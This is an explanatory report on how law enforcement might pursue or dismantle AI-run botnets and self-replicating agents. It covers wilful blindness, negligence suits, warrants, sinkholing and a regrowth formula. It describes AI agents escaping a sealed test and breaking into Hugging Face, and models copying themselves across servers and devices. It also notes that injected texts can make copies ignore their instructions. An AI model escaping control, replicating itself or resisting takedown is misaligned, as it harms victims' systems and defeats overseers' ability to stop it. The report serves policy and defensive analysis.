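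Prosecutors can sometimes also prove knowledge through the doctrine of wilful blindness, under which a court can treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory by the US law firm Alston & Bird, discusses how this might apply to AI agents. The firm thinks intent is hardest to prove when an agent does something its developer neither authorised nor expected. However, evidence that the developer had ignored warnings, switched off safety controls or given the agent excessive permissions could make it easier to prove.

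Alston & Bird published its advice in July, before METR and Redwood reported on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's alert of 27 June probably isn't enough to show wilful blindness, though it looks like the kind of evidence the firm had in mind. The alert concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network, two weeks before the attack. To be wilfully blind, engineers who saw it would have had to believe that the agents were likely to break into other companies and choose not to find out. They may have misjudged what they saw, which would be negligence.

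A company whose agents broke out now would have a weaker defence. Alston & Bird's view assumes that the agent or model has not done anything similar before, and the disclosures of 2026 have shown every developer that agents can escape a sealed test.

Senator Josh Hawley, who had opened an investigation into the break-ins, asked FBI Director Kash Patel about them at a congressional hearing in September 2026. Patel called the problem "the new frontier" and said the FBI should pursue people who created rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He did not want to punish those who had "created something lawfully" that a criminal later altered and spread. The FBI had not publicly announced an investigation of any of the companies by late September.

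Patel's answer covers models built for crime and lawful models used by criminals. The Hugging Face attack fits neither case, because OpenAI built its models lawfully and no criminal altered them. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, has said only that the Justice Department will investigate anyone associated with AI who breaks criminal law. An executive order in June had already directed prosecutors to prioritize hacking that involves AI, but it did not change what they have to prove.

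### Negligence and lawsuits

A victim who sues for negligence in a civil court does not have to prove intent. The victim only has to show that, more likely than not, the company failed to take reasonable care and this caused the loss. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and chief information security officer at the software company Ivanti, compared a developer to someone who keeps a tiger in an unlocked cage, not wanting it to hurt anybody but knowing that it might. Nelson wasn't sure that the comparison was entirely fair to AI companies.

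The impossible tasks, the training that discouraged agents from giving up and the alert in June would all help someone suing OpenAI for negligence. The company could reply that nobody had foreseen agents working together on this scale. It has called the behaviour "unprecedented", and its technical report describes the break-in as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

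Victims can also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example to recover the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. They would still have to prove a violation of the Act, which again raises the question of intent. One court has already applied the Act to an AI agent, in Amazon's suit against Perplexity, whose AI browser shopped on Amazon using customers' accounts with their permission. The judge granted a preliminary injunction, mainly because the browser had allegedly continued to use the site after Amazon told Perplexity to stop. The judge did not require proof that a person had ordered each visit. The injunction is on hold while an appeals court considers the case, and shopping with a customer's password is very different from breaking in.

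Under a recent change in California, companies that develop, modify or use an AI system generally cannot escape civil liability just by arguing that the system acted on its own. A victim still has to prove everything else, including that the company's conduct caused the harm. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI companies wanted an exemption from liability and that he opposed it.

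A lawsuit needs a defendant. It can work well against a company with a known address, money in American banks and customers to lose. It is much less useful against a developer in a country whose courts will not enforce an American judgment.

### Who would be left to arrest

So far, the most familiar case is a criminal using AI. The FBI warned on 13 November that hackers were using an open-source AI tool to automate much of a break-in, according to AND Magazine's *Part 2*, a newsletter that relies on press reports of the warning. Chandrasekaran considers hackers with AI tools a bigger threat currently than AI systems that act on their own.

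The law firm Alston & Bird expects courts to treat an AI agent that someone has told to hack as a tool, and to attribute the intent to the person who gave the order. An operator who used AI to run a botnet would still need to pay for servers and cash out his earnings, and he would be as safe from arrest in Moscow as he is now. But he might need far fewer staff. The leaked chats that exposed Conti and Trickbot existed because dozens of people had to talk to each other. An operator who gives orders only to software has no colleagues who might leak his messages or testify against him, though the software may keep records.

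If a developer's system gets loose, as in the Hugging Face attack, there may be nobody who has committed a crime. But police know which company to investigate. They can ask a court to order it to hand over records, question its engineers, and charge them if they find evidence of something worse than carelessness. The company can also help stop the system, and victims can sue the company. Even if the system has copied itself to stolen machines, investigators might be able to trace the copies to the company, because nobody else should have the parameters of an unpublished model.

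There would be no one to arrest if police could not tell who had launched an open-weight model running on hijacked machines. All the models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests are public. Suppose police examine a hijacked server and find a copy of a public model, along with software for spreading it. The server's owner is a victim. The file shows who trained the model but not who launched this copy, because everyone who downloaded the model has the same file. Patel's answer to Congress suggests that the FBI would not pursue a developer for lawfully releasing a model. The police would therefore have no suspect and no company with records of what the system had done, and the victims would have nobody obvious to sue.

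Even so, somebody probably started the worm. An open-weight model is a file that does nothing until someone loads it onto a computer and gives it a task. In Palisade's experiment, one instruction from a researcher set off the entire chain. Air and colleagues distinguish worms that people release on purpose from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. They note that a rogue agent faces extra obstacles, such as getting its own parameters out of the company that holds them. A company's agent could avoid that obstacle by installing a public model instead, as Claude and GPT did in the tests when researchers told them to. If an agent did this unprompted, nobody would have decided to release the worm, although some company would have been running the agent.

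It is unclear how likely an agent is to try to replicate itself. Air and colleagues cite research in which over half of the models tested attempted to replicate when researchers put them under pressure and gave them access to a cluster of computers. Britain's AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its tests, although the models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Experiments designed to provoke replication are weak evidence of how often models would attempt it unprovoked.

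If a person did start the botnet, the charge would depend on what that person intended. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm in 1988 that copied itself so fast that many of the computers it infected slowed to a stop. He said he hadn't meant to cause damage, but a court convicted him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 1991 because prosecutors had to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access. Someone who deliberately released an AI worm and then lost control of it could expect similar treatment.

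The law is less clear about a person who gave an agent a vague but lawful task. Alston & Bird thinks a court might ask whether the break-in was a foreseeable result of the instructions, given what the person knew about the agent's abilities. "Find me some free computing power" might be enough if the person knew the agent was good at hacking.

Finding that person could be very difficult. In Palisade's chain every copy carried the original instruction, so investigators might learn from an infected machine what the person had asked for, but not the person's name. The instruction would be good evidence of intent. To identify the person, they would probably have to trace the infections back to the first machine and find out who had rented or used it, and that machine might have been wiped long before.

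Investigators would also lack many of the clues that usually identify operators. The FBI could build its case against Obrezko from emails and payments because the hackers kept using their accounts. Someone who started an AI botnet and never contacted it again would leave much less evidence. He would also give up most of the profit, since the botnet could not pay him without creating a link to him. Ordinary criminals have little reason to do this, so the remaining candidates are governments, people who want to cause damage, and people who start a botnet by accident.

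The threat of prison might still deter some of them, although under Becker's formula it has little force when the chance of capture is small. Arresting the operator of an ordinary botnet removes the person who would rebuild it, but these copies would go on spreading even if the person who started them were in custody.

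## Which takedown methods work without an arrest

No police force has publicly reported taking down a botnet that an AI system was running by itself, so anyone planning for one has to reason from takedowns of ordinary botnets and from what such a system would need to keep going. In the table, "precedent" means that defenders have used the method against ordinary botnets or hackers, and that it acts on machines or services in a way that shouldn't depend on whether a person or an AI gives the orders. "Inference" means the entry rests on reasoning alone.

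| Method | What it acts on | Effect on an AI operator | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | The operator's reputation and freedom to travel | None | Inference |
| Indictment | A person's legal position | None, but prosecutors could charge someone who launched or hosted the system | Inference |
| Arrest | A person's liberty | None, if the copies run without help | Inference |
| Informants | What associates know | Little, though captured machines may hold records | Inference |
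| Sanctions | People and firms that deal with the operator | Some, if the system buys services | Inference |
| Forfeiture | Money | Some, if the system needs money | Inference |
| Seizing servers | Computers that direct the network | Large if the network has a centre, otherwise small | Precedent for networks with a centre |
| Sinkholing | Contact between infected machines and whatever directs them | Large, unless each machine can work alone | Precedent for cutting contact, inference for the rest |
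| Remote removal | Malware on infected machines | Large on every machine it reaches | Precedent |
| Blocking by internet providers | Infected machines' connections | Large where providers cooperate | Precedent |
| Patching | Machines that the malware has not yet infected | Large but slow | Precedent |
| Cutting off hosting and rented computing | Rented servers and online accounts | Large if the system rents, none on hijacked machines | Precedent for human customers |

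### What an AI operator lacks and what it needs

An operator whom police name, charge or arrest can lose his reputation, his ability to travel abroad or his freedom, but an AI system has none of these to lose and no home for police to search. In Becker's formula, even certain capture does not deter if it brings no loss. A system that planned ahead might avoid actions likely to get it shut down, because a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, but losing one copy out of thousands would matter very little.

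A program that ran a botnet on its own would also have no associates to inform on it, unless it paid people to help. Leaked chats exposed Conti and Trickbot, and a confidential source helped the FBI disrupt the BlackCat ransomware group in 2023, according to a news report that Wilde and Landi cite. A reward would not tempt a copy of the program to inform. Investigators might still find useful records on a captured machine. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, left one another tens of thousands of messages.

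The system would still need machines, electricity and a network connection. The owners of hijacked devices pay for all three, so a botnet like this could probably survive without money. Other designs would need more. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that Anthropic's researchers also imagine a model that breaks into data centres, or one that "scams people for compute credits".

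A cloud company could cut off an AI system that rented its computers, as it can any customer, if it knew what it was hosting. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from new technologies, describes a system that escapes its developer by renting from a cloud company. "So now there's no one to turn you off," he says, but the cloud company still could. In 2025, Anthropic similarly banned the accounts of suspected Chinese state hackers who were using Claude to attack about 30 organisations.

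Some agents also depend on outside companies for the language model they run on. *personality self replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, discusses agents like OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source program that sends questions to a language model. Such an agent can copy itself by copying the files. But if the model belongs to a company, every copy stops working when the company closes the account the copies use. The post predicts that these agents will be about as hard to shut down as computer viruses, presumably because a copy could use another account or model.

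Sanctions could discourage companies from selling services to an AI system, but it is unclear whether a government could sanction a program. The US Treasury came close in 2022, when it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency payments to hide their origin. In 2024 an appeals court ruled that the unchangeable parts of the software were not property the Treasury could block, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025. Sanctioning people who knowingly hosted an AI system would carry less legal risk.

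Forfeiture fits the case better because a civil suit like the one over Qakbot's cryptocurrency is against the money itself and needs no defendant. Forfeiture would work only against a system that had to buy things.

### Methods that act on machines

Seizing servers would work well against the AI botnets that Bailey, the Georgia Tech professor, expects, in which a small program on each device takes orders from elsewhere. In Anthropic's replication test, the one open-weight model that completed the sequence ran on a separate server. Tom's Hardware reports that the other open-weight models could not finish without that model's direction, so seizing its server would have stopped the spread.

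Sinkholing a human-run botnet leaves the infected machines without orders. A machine that held a complete AI model and its instructions could keep operating without new orders. But a model too big for one device has to run on several at once, as Anthropic's did on 15 television boxes. Such a model would stop working if defenders cut the links between the devices, so sinkholing might disrupt this sort of AI botnet more than an ordinary one.

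Police have removed malware remotely in several cases besides Qakbot, sometimes without taking over a botnet first. In 2021 Chinese hackers left backdoors on Microsoft Exchange email servers. According to Wilde and Landi, the FBI obtained a warrant, had an outside expert check its method, deleted the backdoors and told the owners afterwards. In 2022 the FBI deleted Cyclops Blink, malware linked to Russian military intelligence, and also blocked remote access to the infected devices' administrative controls until their owners restored it. Blocking access matters more against malware that spreads by itself, which could otherwise reinfect a cleaned machine immediately.

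An AI botnet might react while police were removing it, whereas Qakbot's malware could do nothing new until its operators noticed the takedown. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) mentions the possibility of AI botnets "fighting takedown attempts". Police would therefore have a stronger reason to clean as many machines as possible at once when removing an AI botnet.

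Internet providers can tell customers that a device is infected and limit their connection to a short list of safe websites. Anthropic suggests using this method against AI worms, and Engadget reports that it was very effective against Mirai. Providers don't need to know who or what is running the botnet, and they can act without changing anything on the customer's device.

Patching protects machines the botnet has not reached. The break-in in Anthropic's test used a connection that required no password, and Britain already bans easily guessed default passwords on smart devices. Bailey told Engadget that well-secured devices would cause trouble even for a rogue agent. But patching is slow. The telecoms company Verizon reported in 2024 that organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Many cheap household devices never receive regular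 updates.

### How quickly a network grows back

After a takedown, a human operator decides whether to rebuild and how hard to try. A network that spreads by itself would start regrowing at once from whatever machines the defenders missed. If it doubles in size every D days and defenders remove a share r of its machines, the time it needs to regain its old size is

T = D × log₂(1 / (1 − r))

To see why, suppose the network had N machines. The takedown leaves (1 − r) × N, which grow to (1 − r) × N × 2^(t/D) after t days. The formula gives the t at which this equals N again.

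With 99% of the machines removed, the network has to grow a hundredfold. That takes about 6.64 doublings, since 2 to the power of 6.64 is roughly 100. Anthropic's researchers expect a doubling time of "days", so five days is a reasonable value to try, and the network would recover in about 33 days. For a network of one million machines:

| Share removed | Machines left | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
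| 50% | 500,000 | 5 days |
| 90% | 100,000 | 17 days |
| 99% | 10,000 | 33 days |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 50 days |
| 99.99% | 100 | 66 days |

Each time defenders cut the number of survivors to a tenth, they gain only about 17 days. Recovery time is proportional to D, so if patching slowed the spread enough to double D to ten days, every recovery time in the table would double too.

The formula assumes that defenders act only once, that the surviving machines can still spread the malware, and that D stays the same. D would probably rise as the network ran out of vulnerable machines, so these times may be too short. They could also be too long if the system learned to spread faster. No one has measured D for a real AI botnet.

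A botnet's removal is permanent if no working copy survives, or if the survivors can no longer replace themselves. Suppose each infected machine would infect two others before somebody cleaned it. If owners had patched more than half of the vulnerable machines, each infected machine would infect fewer than one other on average, and the network would shrink until it disappeared. Defenders could get the same result by continuing to clean machines. If the network doubled every five days, removing about 13% of the infected machines each day would hold its size constant, and removing more would shrink it. Steady cleaning by internet providers might therefore achieve more than a single large takedown.

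A network of small devices might also fail before it lost every device. If a model needs 15 devices to run, it cannot run on the ten that survive.

### Weaknesses that copies share

Copies of a program share the same flaws, and defenders have used this against ordinary malware. In 2017 a security researcher largely halted the WannaCry ransomware by registering a web address. Each copy tried to contact the address before doing damage, and shut down if it got an answer. In 2023 somebody sent a command that disabled much of Mozi, a botnet of household devices.

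Copies of an AI model could share subtler weaknesses. Certain texts can make a model ignore its instructions, and a text that works on one copy should usually work on another with the same instructions. Finding such a text tends to take hundreds or thousands of attempts, and defenders would be unlikely to manage that many against an agent they met briefly on a hijacked server. If the agent used an open-weight model, whoever launched it would be hard to trace, but defenders could download the same model and test it for as long as they liked.

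They would still have to get the agents to read the text, for instance by placing it in files on decoy computers. Decoys seem to distract AI agents quite well. In one set of experiments, AI attackers spent about 90% of their commands on fake resources.

The copies may also become less alike over time. In Anthropic's tests, according to Engadget, copies passed notes to their successors, and the later ones got better at setting up models on new hardware. Two copies with the same parameters but different notes may respond differently to the same text. A shared weakness would probably let defenders disable many copies at once, but perhaps not all of them.

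### Machines in uncooperative states

Operators such as Bogachev and Gallyamov depend on Russia to keep them out of foreign courts. An AI system needs no such protection, because nobody can put it on trial. But its machines would be in many countries, and some of those countries would not help shut them down. American police cannot enter a Russian data centre or order a Russian internet provider to disconnect a customer. A network that lost every machine in cooperative countries could regrow from the machines that remained.

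Police can sometimes remove malware remotely from computers in other countries. Computers infected with Qakbot everywhere contacted the server that the FBI had substituted for the botnet's own, so the uninstaller could reach countries that had never agreed to the operation. Without a common server, police would need another way into each machine, and the owner's government might treat the intrusion as an attack. Wilde and Landi write that states broadly accept that hacking computers on another state's territory can violate its sovereignty, but that there are often valid reasons for doing it. They add that such operations may gradually become acceptable under international law if other governments stay silent about them.

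Some states that shelter botnet operators might help more against a botnet that has no operator. Russia's bargain with its hackers works because they mainly attack foreigners, but no one would be steering a botnet without an operator away from Russian computers. The Russian government would gain little from protecting it and could lose a good deal. International law also requires states to take reasonable steps against serious harm to other countries from their territory, though this duty is hard to enforce. This expectation of more help is an inference, and a government might choose to wait if it thought the botnet was hurting its rivals more than itself.

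Someone in a safe harbor such as St. Petersburg could also deliberately run copies of the system on his own servers and restart the network each time foreign police took it down. The formula would then underestimate the problem, because the network could return even after defenders had removed every infected machine elsewhere. But authorities would again have a person to name, charge and sanction, as well as money and suppliers to pursue.

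### Who has the authority to act

In the United States the FBI would probably rely on Rule 41, as it did against Qakbot. The rule's botnet provision covers investigations of one crime, damaging computers in violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The rule also lets a judge approve a remote search when criminals have used technology to conceal a computer's location.

Relying on a criminal warrant might cause trouble if a company's agent had escaped by accident, because the crime generally requires a person who acted knowingly. A judge needs only probable cause, and early in an outbreak the police would have good reason to suspect that somebody had released the malware on purpose. Once they knew the release was accidental, the basis for a warrant would be weaker. No court appears to have faced this question.

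Wilde and Landi report a broader criticism that using investigative powers to remove malware "stretch[es] the concept of criminal warrants beyond recognition." Some legal scholars think such operations might not survive a court challenge unless Congress passes a law to support them. The objection would be stronger where no prosecution could follow.

A civil suit is an alternative to a criminal warrant. In 2011 the Justice Department sued 13 "John Does" over Coreflood, a botnet that had infected more than two million computers. Without having to identify the defendants, the department obtained an order that let it take over the command servers and send infected computers a command to disable the malware.

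Britain and France expanded their police's hacking powers in 2016. Germany did so in 2017 and again in 2021, and the Netherlands and Australia have passed similar laws. According to Wilde and Landi, analysts think such laws could let police treat a computer whose location is unknown as if it were in their own country. They quote a police official who said that governments "will have to move toward a place where they can move quickly". A court gave the FBI fourteen days to remove Qakbot, and a network that doubled every five days would grow about sevenfold in that time.

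Armed forces may be able to act faster. US Cyber Command reportedly disrupted Trickbot before the 2020 election, but Trickbot recovered. Wilde and Landi prefer police to lead against ordinary criminals, partly because police answer to courts in public and military operations abroad could provoke more attacks than they prevent. If an AI ran the botnet, one of their arguments would be weaker because the target would no longer be a foreign civilian, but an operation could still provoke the country where the machines are.

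Companies can also sue for a court order that lets them disable domains or makes providers cut off servers, as Microsoft did against Lumma. But companies worry about being liable for damage. One technology executive told Wilde and Landi, "Businesses focus on profitability", and few can afford to keep disrupting a botnet for months.

### Proposals for AI-run attacks

The most detailed proposals date from 2026 and address what researchers call highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, AI systems that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. The researchers propose to delay the spread of such systems, defend likely targets, detect attacks and disrupt the systems that carry them out.

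To delay the spread, AI companies would protect their models' parameters from theft and give defenders first access to the most dangerous hacking abilities. This would do little about models that anyone can already download. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp has tested ways of removing safeguards from models, told Engadget that there is "nothing robust so far" to prevent an open-weight model from acting as a worm.

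For defence, the researchers want governments to pay for AI tools that find and fix software flaws, especially for hospitals, local utilities and others that cannot afford them. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 86% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code and fixed 68%. The average task took 45 minutes and cost $152. Owners would still have to install the fixes, which is often the slowest step.

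Detection would depend on decoy computers and shared reports. One cloud company might see a strange account and another might see a burst of suspicious traffic, without either recognising an attack. The researchers suggest creating a clearinghouse for such reports and setting common rules on what companies must disclose.

To disrupt an attack, cloud companies would check customers' identities more carefully, since most now verify little beyond a means of payment. They would respond in stages, from suspending an account or slowing its processors to cutting power to a group of machines. Internet providers would block the system's traffic. Governments would agree in advance on how to carry out cross-border takedowns.

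Many of these measures are suited to stopping a powerful system that runs on specialised AI chips, which relatively few companies own. Identity checks at cloud companies would not affect a botnet of hijacked television boxes. Older measures, such as passwords, updates and blocking by internet providers, seem more useful against that kind of botnet. The researchers describe their measures as starting points that nobody has fully tested, and expect that no single one will be enough.

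Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, warn that a state might lose control of an autonomous cyberweapon. They argue that, unlike a drone, which runs out of fuel and ammunition, the software can keep copying itself and attacking. They recommend keeping such weapons away from rogue actors, researching ways to weaken them, and giving vital services backups that do not depend on computers. Backups would give defenders more time by reducing the harm from each week of delay, though they would not remove any infected machines.

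### Whether such a network could be shut down

The headline of Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) is stronger than Anthropic's statement, which was that such a system "would be challenging to shut down, since there's no centralized point to shut off". Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver also thought an AI system that could spread without a central service might be difficult to contain.

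Defenders cut off the machines in GameOver Zeus, Kelihos and Sality, even though all three were peer-to-peer botnets. But Sality had operated for 23 years by then, and an AI system running a similar network might repair its connections in a way those programs could not.

In September 2026, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, described to Gulf News the fear that defenders shut a model down in one place "but it's popping up over in Russia", where they cannot follow. He called this "completely unrealistic", because the most capable models need huge data centres and few computers in the world can run them. His argument is strong for the best models but weaker for small ones, which had already copied themselves between ordinary servers in Palisade's tests. Anthropic published its work on television boxes in October 2026.

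Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a partisan blog post hostile to the company, quotes Anthropic's researchers as calling their test an "upper bound on real-world success" because they had made the break-in trivially easy. The results are therefore little evidence of how such a network would fare against defenders trying to remove it.

Anthropic's researchers recommend making systems harder to infect while preparing for a world in which replicators "are here to stay", according to Cybernews. Old computer worms still circulate on neglected machines years after most owners have patched theirs, and a small AI botnet might survive in the same way, with defenders removing copies about as fast as they appeared. Defenders could probably keep it small if they started early, but eliminating every copy would be much harder, especially in countries that refused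 to help.

Starting a takedown early would matter a great deal. A network of 1,000 machines could easily pass for a minor botnet, but if it doubled every five days, it would reach a million machines in about 50 days. The FBI worked on Qakbot for well over a year before it acted.
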